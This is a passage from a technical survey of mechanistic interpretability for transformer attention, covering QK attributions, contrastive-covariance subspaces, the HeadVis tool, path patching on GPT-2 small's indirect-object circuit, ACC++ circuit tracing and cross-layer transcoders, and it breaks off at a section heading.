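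Kamath and colleagues tested this account by weakening the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only inside the QK circuits of the chosen heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

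An attention score can also have several independent causes. Given "Aunt Mary Sue" and then "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". In the heads involved, a "Mary" feature matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak. Describing these heads as copying whatever came after "Mary" would therefore miss the match between the features for names of aunts and uncles.

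On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the important heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. A query-side bias gave them some tendency to do this in any context, and the tendency was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues supported this account by suppressing the "correct answer" features at the right option and injecting them at a wrong one. How the model computed these features remained unclear, because reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

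This mechanism cannot apply to every multiple-choice prompt. If the options come before the question, the model processes them before it knows the question, so it cannot yet mark one as correct. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a blog post, tested Llama 3 models with both orders. The post acknowledges that correct-answer features may help in specific cases, and that listing the heads that directly affect the output only partly describes the mechanism. The tests also used a different family of models, so they limit how far the account generalises but do not refute it for Haiku.

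Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. They found two groups of heads that attend from the colour to "banana". In the "concordance heads", the pair banana and yellow raised the attention score and the pair banana and red lowered it. In the "discordance heads", the signs were reversed. The two groups write different information, which later features turn into "Yes" or "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this.

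To test this, Kamath and colleagues added a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Here a feature for numbers that rise in steps of five interacted with the second number in the sum. The model may therefore check a property of the proposed answer without calculating the sum. The researchers call their conclusion preliminary and don't know how many kinds of property these heads can check.

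QK attributions are simplest in a standard attention layer, but many models use rotary position embeddings. These change the linear query and key maps according to position, so the score also depends on information that isn't in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues think the expansion can be adapted to rotary embeddings, but they did not study how position affected the heads in the "Aunt Sally" example. If the context contained several names with titles, position might determine which one the heads attended to.

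### Finding the subspace for a chosen property

QK attributions depend on the features that an autoencoder happened to learn. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) avoids training an autoencoder. It starts from a property that the researcher suspects matters and looks for the directions in a head's queries and keys where that property affects the attention score.

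For each query $q$, they take a key $k^+$ that matches it on the property and a key $k^-$ that does not, while holding other properties constant. They average the outer product of query and key over many examples of each kind and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

Anything that the matching and non-matching keys share contributes equally to both averages and cancels. The remaining matrix, of size $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{head}}$, reflects only the chosen property. A singular value decomposition then splits it into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, ordered by strength. Lee and colleagues keep the fewest pairs that capture 99 per cent of the matrix's squared size. The number of pairs is their estimate of the property's rank, or how many dimensions the head uses for it.

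Lee and colleagues first tried the method on a task with a known answer. A single attention head received 16 vectors, each of which encoded two hidden variables and one of ten labels. Another vector encoded the same hidden variables as one of the 16, but in a different way, and the head had to retrieve the matching vector's label. In most settings the trained heads were 99 per cent accurate. The method recovered the number of dimensions of both variables as long as the head had enough dimensions for them. When the researchers swapped two vectors' coordinates in the subspaces recovered for both variables, all the attention moved from the original vector to the other one. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces generally had much less effect.

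The test also showed two ways the results can mislead. If the variables together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in overlapping directions and the estimated ranks were wrong. When the head had enough dimensions, it sometimes split one variable into coordinates that varied independently. The method still found the variable the researchers had defined, but the head was using smaller units.

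In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues studied filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each took up a single dimension. Swapping coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved attention from one category to another, such as from fruits to animals, far more effectively than swapping them in a random subspace of the same size. Some attention did not move, so the heads probably also use properties that the method did not capture.

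They also studied how the model answers questions such as "Which box is the banana in?" after reading a list of objects and boxes. The model can find the box by matching the word "banana" or by matching the banana's place in the order, such as second. Heads that often attended to the right box used both methods. The subspace for order usually had two or three dimensions, and the one for the word's identity had nine or ten. Swapping either subspace moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Lee and colleagues report similar experiments on Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

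Researchers can also use these subspaces to divide up an attention score. They split the query into a part in the order subspace, a part in the word-identity subspace and a remainder, then multiply each part by the key to get its share of the score. In one example, the order part wrongly favoured one box and the word-identity part wrongly favoured another. Such errors are easy to miss in the final attention pattern. The remainder's share is the amount of the score that the two properties leave unexplained. If the subspaces overlap, the shares depend on which one the researcher removes first.

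The method's main weakness is that someone has to know which property to test. A researcher who did not suspect that the model tracks the order of the boxes would have no reason to build the necessary pairs. QK attributions can suggest such a property, but only if the autoencoder has learned a suitable feature.

### A head's role beyond the task

Both methods usually begin with a chosen prompt or task, but a head may behave differently on other text, as McDougall and colleagues found with the copy-suppressing head L10H7. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for examining heads on a broad sample of text.

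The tool HeadVis plots all of a model's heads by measures such as an induction score, which is the average attention that fits literal copying of an earlier sequence. The user can choose a head, browse texts on which it is highly active and see which tokens attend to which. Other views list the tokens that receive the most attention and plot the head's query, key and output vectors in a few dimensions. If the model has a sparse dictionary of features, HeadVis can also calculate QK attributions and the equivalent OV attributions. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that the website Neuronpedia offered the tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models by June 2026.

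Luger and colleagues examined four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One was an induction head that matched loosely. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" had not appeared before, so an induction head limited to exact matches would have found none. On the query side, a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacted with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as in ordinary induction.

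Another head was known from earlier work for helping to measure the width of a line of text. On broader text it did three unrelated things. It attended from one line break to an earlier one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1". The query, key and output vectors for these behaviours formed separate clusters, which supports the view that the head has three distinct roles.

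Even for the simple behaviour with years, the individual attributions did not give a complete rule. Based on them, the head appeared to respond to any year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed sentence, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Luger and colleagues also returned to a head that Anthropic had studied on multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most contained such a question, and it also responded during sentiment classification and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, a key-side feature for relevant content matched a query-side feature for being about to produce that content, and the head copied the content. The head's key weights mapped the "correct answer" feature close to other features for relevant content, even though these features pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the residual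 stream. They think the head probably has one general role, but they examined only a handful of examples and could not state the role precisely enough to test it across the dataset.

The last head often attended between places and people. Luger and colleagues guessed that it attends between things that do not belong together, and wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when only four were. In 98 per cent of cases, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. The head's weights produced this preference. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average cosine similarity of +0.17, but the head's query for the country and its keys for those cities had an average similarity of −0.47.

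This head was harder to interpret on ordinary text. In one example, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The attributions showed a feature for Zambia at "a", which an earlier head had written there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits the idea that the head attends more strongly to mismatches. Other African countries gave a median of 0.27, so most were above Zambia but well below Ivory Coast. Many of the head's other examples did not clearly fit this idea, and some had nothing to do with places. The 98 per cent result therefore describes only one part of the head's behaviour, on sentences written to isolate it.

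### Competition between tokens

QK attributions explain the score for one pair of tokens, but the softmax compares that score with the scores of all the other tokens. The attributions for one pair therefore can't show whether a head attends to "Lyon" because that token's score is high or because all the other scores are low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for the other tokens, including the negative terms, but a person has to search them for the comparisons that matter.

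Negative contributions to the attention score matter especially when a head does not attend. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) traced signals between pairs of heads through positive contributions, but it also reports that a few strongly negative ones often determined when a head stayed inactive. A method that traces only positive contributions would miss these.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turned pairs of features into rules about the text, using features of each head's output in GPT-2 small. The simplest kind of rule is a skip-gram. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English". If the city is Montreal, a competing pair may draw the attention away and suppress "English". When both kinds of city appear, the outcome can depend on the number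 of each.

About 100 skip-gram rules described most of the features well, though less well in higher layers. For most features with such a rule, the weights also contained a possible distractor, a feature that would receive more attention while suppressing the output. As expected, texts with the distractor tended to produce lower activations. Friedman and colleagues point out that researchers who study only texts that activate a feature are unlikely to discover what suppresses it.

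One way to account for the competition between tokens is to compare a token's score with the others' scores before splitting it into terms, as in the calculation for Lyon and Oslo. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) studies such relative scores using a singular value decomposition of the head's weights. In a toy model, a few pairs of directions accounted for the attention only when the relevant features were present. In heads from a Pythia model, the decomposition generally became sparser over training. Fewer terms make the comparison easier to inspect, but someone still has to work out what each direction means.

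Luger and colleagues also suggest that a head could attend to A if A is present and otherwise to B, by giving A a higher score. Attributions for the pair with B would look the same whether or not the text contained A. The researchers have not tested this possibility and do not know how often heads use such a priority rule.

### Bias terms

Two of the four groups of terms in the expanded score have no influence on where the head attends: those that join a query feature with the key-side bias, and the one that joins the two biases. Apart from the effects of normalisation, these terms add the same amount to the score of every token the head could attend to, so they cancel in the softmax.

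The term that joins the query-side bias with a key feature affects where the head attends, because it varies between tokens. In Kamath and colleagues' examples, it made some heads tend to attend to names and others to correct answers. This preference is the same whatever features are active at the query, so it cannot explain why a head behaves differently in two contexts. The split between bias and features also depends on the autoencoder. A different autoencoder could represent as a feature something the first treated as constant, which would move part of the score from the bias to that feature. Both autoencoders would also leave some of the score in error terms, which have no labels.

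### Behaviour spread over several heads

A single head may also be the wrong unit to explain. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues), an informal research update from Anthropic, looks for features that several heads carry together. The researchers trained an auxiliary network to reproduce an attention layer's output and let each feature combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the network needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. A comparison across two layers also favoured features that both layers share.

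This evidence is indirect, and Jermyn and colleagues present it as preliminary. Toy models show how such sharing could work. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, two heads each raise the logits of several possible answers, so neither head's output identifies the correct answer by itself. The correct answer is the only one whose logit both heads raise. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours in language models become clear only when several heads are viewed together, but in May 2026 they said they had no confirmed example.

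*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces the original attention heads with a larger set of new ones, only some of which are active at a time. In a two-layer model, the paper combines these heads with transcoders and uses pairs of features to trace an induction circuit. This approach can split up the roles of a single original head, or gather a role that was spread across several heads. But the new heads still have QK circuits with many dimensions, so researchers would still have to explain where each one attends.

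Jermyn and colleagues tried to simplify the QK circuit by learning matched pairs of query and key features, where each pair affected the score through a single dimension. About a thousand pairs accounted for nearly all of the effect on the score, and all of these concerned induction. Some were easy to understand, such as one that matched surnames. But reproducing the original attention patterns accurately required too many pairs to be active at once. Luger and colleagues likewise doubt that one-dimensional units can approximate every head. The head they studied on multiple-choice questions may have a single role that needs many dimensions, in which case dividing it into simpler parts would not make it easier to explain.

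## How do attention heads cooperate to carry out a task?

An attention head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so an earlier head can change what a later head does by writing to that stream. Elhage and colleagues called this composition. Explaining a circuit of heads largely means working out which heads compose, and whether they do so through queries, keys or values.

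### Composition and the induction circuit

In query composition, an earlier head writes to the position a later head attends from, changing which tokens the later head attends to most. In key composition, the earlier head writes to a position the later head could attend to, changing how well that position matches the query. In value composition, the earlier head writes to the attended position, changing the information the later head copies from it.

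Suppose the earlier head adds $o_q$ to the stream at the attending position and $o_k$ at the attended one. Ignoring normalisation and the constant scale, the later head's score becomes

$$(x_q + o_q)^\top W_{QK}(x_k + o_k) = x_q^\top W_{QK}x_k + o_q^\top W_{QK}x_k + x_q^\top W_{QK}o_k + o_q^\top W_{QK}o_k$$

The second term is the effect of query composition, the third is that of key composition, and the last depends on both. Value composition adds $W_O W_V o_k$, multiplied by the attention weight, to the later head's output, but doesn't affect the score.

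The smallest well-known example is the induction circuit, which consists of two heads in different layers. Suppose each name in the text "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage, and Ada" is one token. At "Lovelace", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes information about "Ada" into the residual stream. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches the position of "Lovelace", because the earlier head marked that position as following "Ada". The induction head attends there, copies "Lovelace" and raises its logit.

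This is key composition, and the term responsible for it is

$$x_{\text{second Ada}}^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}}\, x_{\text{first Ada}}$$

which is large when the two tokens are the same. A head in the first layer couldn't find the match, because the vector at "Lovelace" would hold only that token and its position. The previous-token head makes its essential contribution at "Lovelace", not at the last position, so direct logit attribution misses it, yet the circuit doesn't work without it.

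### Path patching

Activation patching on the previous-token head would show that it matters, but not that it acts through the induction head's keys. To test individual connections, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching. The method takes two prompts, a sender (an attention head) and a receiver (the queries, keys or values of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream). It has five steps:

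1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the altered prompt, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Prepare another run on the original prompt. Give the sender its output from the altered prompt, and freeze every other attention head at its original output.
3. Carry out that run, letting the MLP layers and normalisation recompute, and record what the receiver would have computed from its changed input.
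4. Run the original prompt one last time with nothing changed except the receiver, which takes the recorded value. Everything after the receiver recomputes as usual.
5. Compare the logits with those from the first run.

Path patching isolates the connection between two heads by freezing the other heads. Suppose head A affects the answer only through head C, which it reaches both directly and through head B. The correct answer leads by 4 logits. Replacing A's output and letting everything recompute reduces the lead to 1. Path patching from A to C keeps B at its original output, and reduces the lead only to 3. The direct connection from A to C therefore accounts for 1 logit of the 3-logit drop, and the other 2 depend on B.

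"Direct" here means that no other attention head lies on the path. A path from the sender to the receiver can still pass through an MLP layer, because the MLP layers recompute their outputs. Direct logit attribution is stricter because it also excludes paths through MLP layers.

### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They believed this was the largest attempt yet to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output.

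The prompts came from 15 templates, filled in with first names, places and objects that were each a single token. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. It gave the correct name an average probability of 49 per cent.

The altered prompts had the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice and no answer stood out. The researchers also used these prompts for mean ablation, averaging activations over prompts with the same template. Averaging over the original prompts would have preserved information the task requires, namely that one name is repeated.

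The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In the table, L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9, and the positions refer to the sentence about Mary and John.

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | first "John" | Mark "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name is repeated, and where |
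| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "John" | "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" | second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final "to" | "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
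| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | final "to" | names | Compensate if the name movers fail |

The model identifies the names in the sentence, eliminates any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first patching the path from each head to the final residual stream and averaging over many prompts. Only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced Mary's lead, and these heads attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

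To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues used each head's OV circuit to calculate which logits it would raise if it attended only to one name. For all three heads, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 increased Mary's lead, and these two heads passed the same copying test with the sign reversed. The researchers guessed that the two heads hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues later explained L10H7 as a copy suppressor.

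The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They reasoned that the keys at "Mary" hold little information about the task because the token comes so early in the sentence, so they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four connections at once moved attention from "Mary" to the first "John", which shows that the S-inhibition heads cause the preference for "Mary" through query composition.

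The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", so the information that the name is repeated must be present at that position. Patching their values identified two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads that supply it, which is an example of value composition. Three other heads, L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9, affected the S-inhibition heads through their keys. These three had more diffuse attention patterns, and the researchers thought they might amplify the signal that the other four write.

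Wang and colleagues also tested the early heads on a string of 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 were among the three heads that attended most strongly to the earlier copy of the current token, and the two previous-token heads attended most strongly to the token just before. L5H5 and L6H9 attended to the token after the earlier copy and raised its logit, as expected of induction heads. In the name task, however, copying the next token would promote "went", which does not help. The S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", but the researchers did not work out how. A head's usual role is therefore only a rough guide to its role in a particular circuit.

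### Position and token signals

The S-inhibition heads could turn the name movers away from the token "John", wherever it occurs, or from the place where "John" first appeared, whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by giving the S-inhibition heads their output from other versions of the sentence. Random names in the same places keep the position signal but remove the token signal. Swapping the first "Mary" and the first "John" reverses the position signal and keeps the token signal. Making Mary the giver, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", reverses both. Combining these changes gave six cases, with the following average leads for the original indirect object:

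| | Position signal kept | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Token signal kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Token signal random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Token signal reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone was enough to make the model prefer "John". The results roughly follow the formula

$$\text{lead} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each variable is 1 for an unchanged signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. The average error was 7 per cent of the original lead.

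The position signal came from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching these heads with outputs from sentences with a different position had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect, so the heads were passing on a pointer to the first "John" rather than the name. Wang and colleagues could not say what form the pointer takes, but they expected it to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John", because adding words to the start of the prompt made no difference.

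### Backup heads and gaps in the explanation

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the lead fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads had taken over, an early example of self-repair. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, using an arbitrary cut-off for effect size. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, one had favoured the first "John", and one had attended to the second "John". The label therefore describes what the heads do together after the ablation and doesn't imply that they share a role in the intact model.

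If the model eliminates a name because it is repeated, as the three-step procedure implies, then repeating the right name should lead to more mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces the two names and the part where John gives something away. The right name's average lead fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the standard prompts. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The result supports the procedure in outline, but the researchers admitted that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behaviour the original analysis did not cover.

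The explanation leaves out the MLP layers, even though the task depends on them. Ablating the first MLP layer alone reversed the model's preference. Ablating any other single MLP layer made little difference, but ablating all the others together also reversed the preference, putting "John" ahead by 1.1 logits. The researchers did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and the circuit failed the hardest of their numerical tests of completeness.

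### What the position signal turned out to be

In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers and examined the induction heads' output at the second "John". Only three features in layer 5 had a large effect on the answer. All three were active on repeated names, some when the first mention came before the word "and" and others when it came after. The position signal apparently encoded the name's place relative to "and", not the distance between the two mentions.

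The researchers then tested this without the autoencoders. They replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 with outputs from prompts that had different names, extra text at the beginning and more text between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept about 93 per cent of the lead that it lost when they set those outputs to zero. When they used prompts that changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43 per cent. The smaller change to the sentence reduced the lead far more, which is strong evidence against both absolute position and distance as the main signal.

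An induction head attends to the token after the first "John" in both cases, but it writes different information. Neither the attention pattern nor a map of heads and positions would show this difference on its own.

### Tracing the signals between heads

Nearly every earlier head writes at least something that affects a later head's queries or keys, so a researcher needs a way to pick out the contributions that matter. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* proposed doing this with the singular value decomposition of the later head's QK matrix:

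$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_k (x_q^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_k)$$

Each pair of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ acts as a channel, and each head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels. On the name task, *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* reports that 20 or fewer channels, often just two or three, were enough to account for a head's score.

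In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella built on this observation by asking what causes a head to attend to a token. They looked for the smallest sets of earlier components and channels such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to those channels. They called this approach attention-causal communication (ACC). To find these sets, they replaced the softmax with a linear measure, the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

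In February 2026, Franco, Rohr and colleagues introduced an improved version called ACC++ in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. It needs only one run of the model on the prompt being studied, without an altered prompt or an autoencoder. For a head that attends from one token to another, it works as follows.

First, ACC++ splits the residual stream at the attending token into the outputs of the earlier components. It projects each output onto each direction $u_k$, so each pair of component and channel becomes a candidate signal. The original ACC chose components and channels separately, which could include pairs that did not matter.

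Next, it scores the candidates by integrated gradients, a method that adds up a candidate's effect while the input grows from zero to its full value. If $C_{ij}$ is what candidate $i$ adds to the score of token $j$, and $s$ is the token that the head attends to, the result is

$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the attention to token $j$ when all scores are multiplied by $t$. The bracket compares what the candidate adds to the chosen token with what it adds to the tokens on average. A candidate that raises every token's score equally therefore gets zero, as it should, because it doesn't affect where the head attends.

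ACC++ then removes the highest-scoring candidate signals one at a time, recalculating the attention after each removal, until the weight on the chosen token falls below a threshold. For the name task in English, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of available tokens. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on "Mary" with 15 tokens available, so the threshold is about 0.17. If removing one signal lowers the weight to 0.45 and removing another lowers it to 0.12, ACC++ stops and adds those two signals to the circuit as connections.

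The method repeats the search on the key side, using the directions $v_k$ and removing each candidate from every token the head could attend to. It traces a whole circuit by starting with the components that directly affect the answer and working back through the heads that sent each signal. For models with rotary position embeddings, it applies the rotation to the token vectors so that each head still has a single QK matrix.

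The resulting circuits are much smaller than those from ACC. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit shrank from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 components and 154 connections. In Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, it shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections. Most signals used a single channel.

The removal step only calculates the effect on one head's attention, not on the model's answer, so Franco and colleagues also intervened on signals in the running model. This often changed performance on the name task, while intervening on random signals had much weaker effects. A more serious gap is that ACC++ does not trace back through MLP layers, so it can show that an MLP layer wrote a signal but not what caused the layer to write it.

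A language model then described each signal based on text where the signal was strong, and another model judged whether the description fitted those examples better than random ones. By this test, 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, because a description only has to do reliably better than chance.

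### Different mechanisms for different prompts

Because ACC++ produces a circuit for each prompt, Franco and colleagues could check whether a model solves every version of a task the same way. They used 3,000 prompts, with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. The indirect object comes first in the ABBA order ("Mary and John … John … Mary"), and the subject comes first in the BABA order ("John and Mary … John … Mary"). They measured how much each pair of circuits differed in connections and channels, then grouped similar circuits.

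In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each order, and wording had little effect. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters, grouped mostly by wording with little separation by order. For example, one wording has people "commuting to the station", so "to" occurs twice, and the model used an extra instance of head L4H5 to mark the second "to" as the one before the answer. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits separated partly by order, but the boundaries were blurred and several clusters mixed both orders and wordings.

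The clusters became more distinct when the comparison included channels, not just components. To see why, Franco and colleagues chose the most typical circuit from each GPT-2 cluster and compared the signals that reached each head. Some heads, such as L5H9, received nearly the same signals in both circuits. The name mover L9H9 was active in both but received very different query-side signals, with a negative cosine similarity.

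In the BABA example, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". L8H6, one of the S-inhibition heads, wrote the matching signal at the final "to", which caused L9H9 to attend to "Kelly". The signal isn't specific to people's names. Some of the texts where it was strongest contain computer code where *y* follows *x*, or the protein names IRS-1 and IRS-2.

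In the ABBA example, the right name comes first, so this signal cannot identify it. Franco and colleagues instead found more general cues, with descriptions such as "structural or sequence-completing token". These descriptions are too vague to explain exactly how the model chooses the name. This part of the evidence also comes from one prompt per cluster, and language models wrote the descriptions and helped pick out the main paths.

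The earlier work with sparse autoencoders on the same connection, from L8H6 to L9H9, independently supports the BABA account. In that order, features for a repeated name before "and" increased attention to the name after "and". In the ABBA order, features for a repeated name after "and" reduced attention to that name, which is inhibition as Wang and colleagues described it. So an S-inhibition head partly promotes the right name in the BABA order and suppresses the wrong one in the ABBA order.

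Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages when they gave mGPT, a multilingual model, 800 versions of the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model mostly used the same heads and MLP layers in all four languages. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so the languages shared some signals while other signals were specific to one language. The Spanish and Portuguese circuits overlapped more than those of other language pairs.

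On average, two languages' circuits differed more when the languages were further apart in syntax (correlation 0.83) and ancestry (0.88). In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84, although its circuits grouped by language rather than by order. Four languages give only six pairs to compare, and Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

These findings change how to read diagrams like the one for the name task. Wang and colleagues averaged their path-patching results over prompts with both name orders. If a connection adds 1 logit to the right answer's lead in one order and subtracts 1 in the other, its average effect is zero, so it drops out of the diagram. A connection that matters in only one order can stay in and appear to belong to a general mechanism. The diagram correctly shows that L9H9 copies the name, but it merges different causes of the head's attention to that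 name.

The number of heads or connections two circuits share doesn't show whether they work the same way. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, circuits with different connections implemented much the same mechanism. GPT-2 small uses many of the same heads for both orders of names, but some of those heads receive different signals depending on the order. Researchers can trace prompts separately and interpret each cluster, but this is easiest when the clusters are as distinct as in GPT-2 small. In Gemma-2 2B, they don't yet know which differences between prompts matter or how many diagrams the task would need.

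## How is the path from prompt to answer traced through features?

Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their explanation of the name task, and ACC++ stops tracing when it reaches one. An attribution graph has the opposite strengths. It divides the work of the MLP layers into features and estimates, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, but it takes the attention patterns as given. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presented the method, building on earlier work with transcoders. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models.

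### A copy of the model that can be traced

Tracing influence through an MLP layer is difficult because its neurons apply a nonlinear function, so the effect of one input depends on the others. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to stand in for all the MLP layers at once. Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it helps to reconstruct the MLP output at that layer and at every later one:

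$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstructed MLP output. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

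Letting features write to many layers, as a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does, shortens the paths through the graph. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next. The CLT collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read. But with separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and features for the two places then reinforced each other. If the original model does this too, the CLT's graph leaves it out.

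The simplest way to use a CLT is to run the model with its MLP layers replaced by the CLT's reconstructions. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50 per cent of them. Errors accumulate because small errors in early layers change the input to later ones.

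To trace a prompt, the researchers build a more exact copy of the model for that prompt, called the local replacement model. They add an error term to each reconstructed MLP output, equal to the original output minus the reconstruction, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The copy then reproduces all the original's activations and logits on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the copy works the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

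### Calculating the edges

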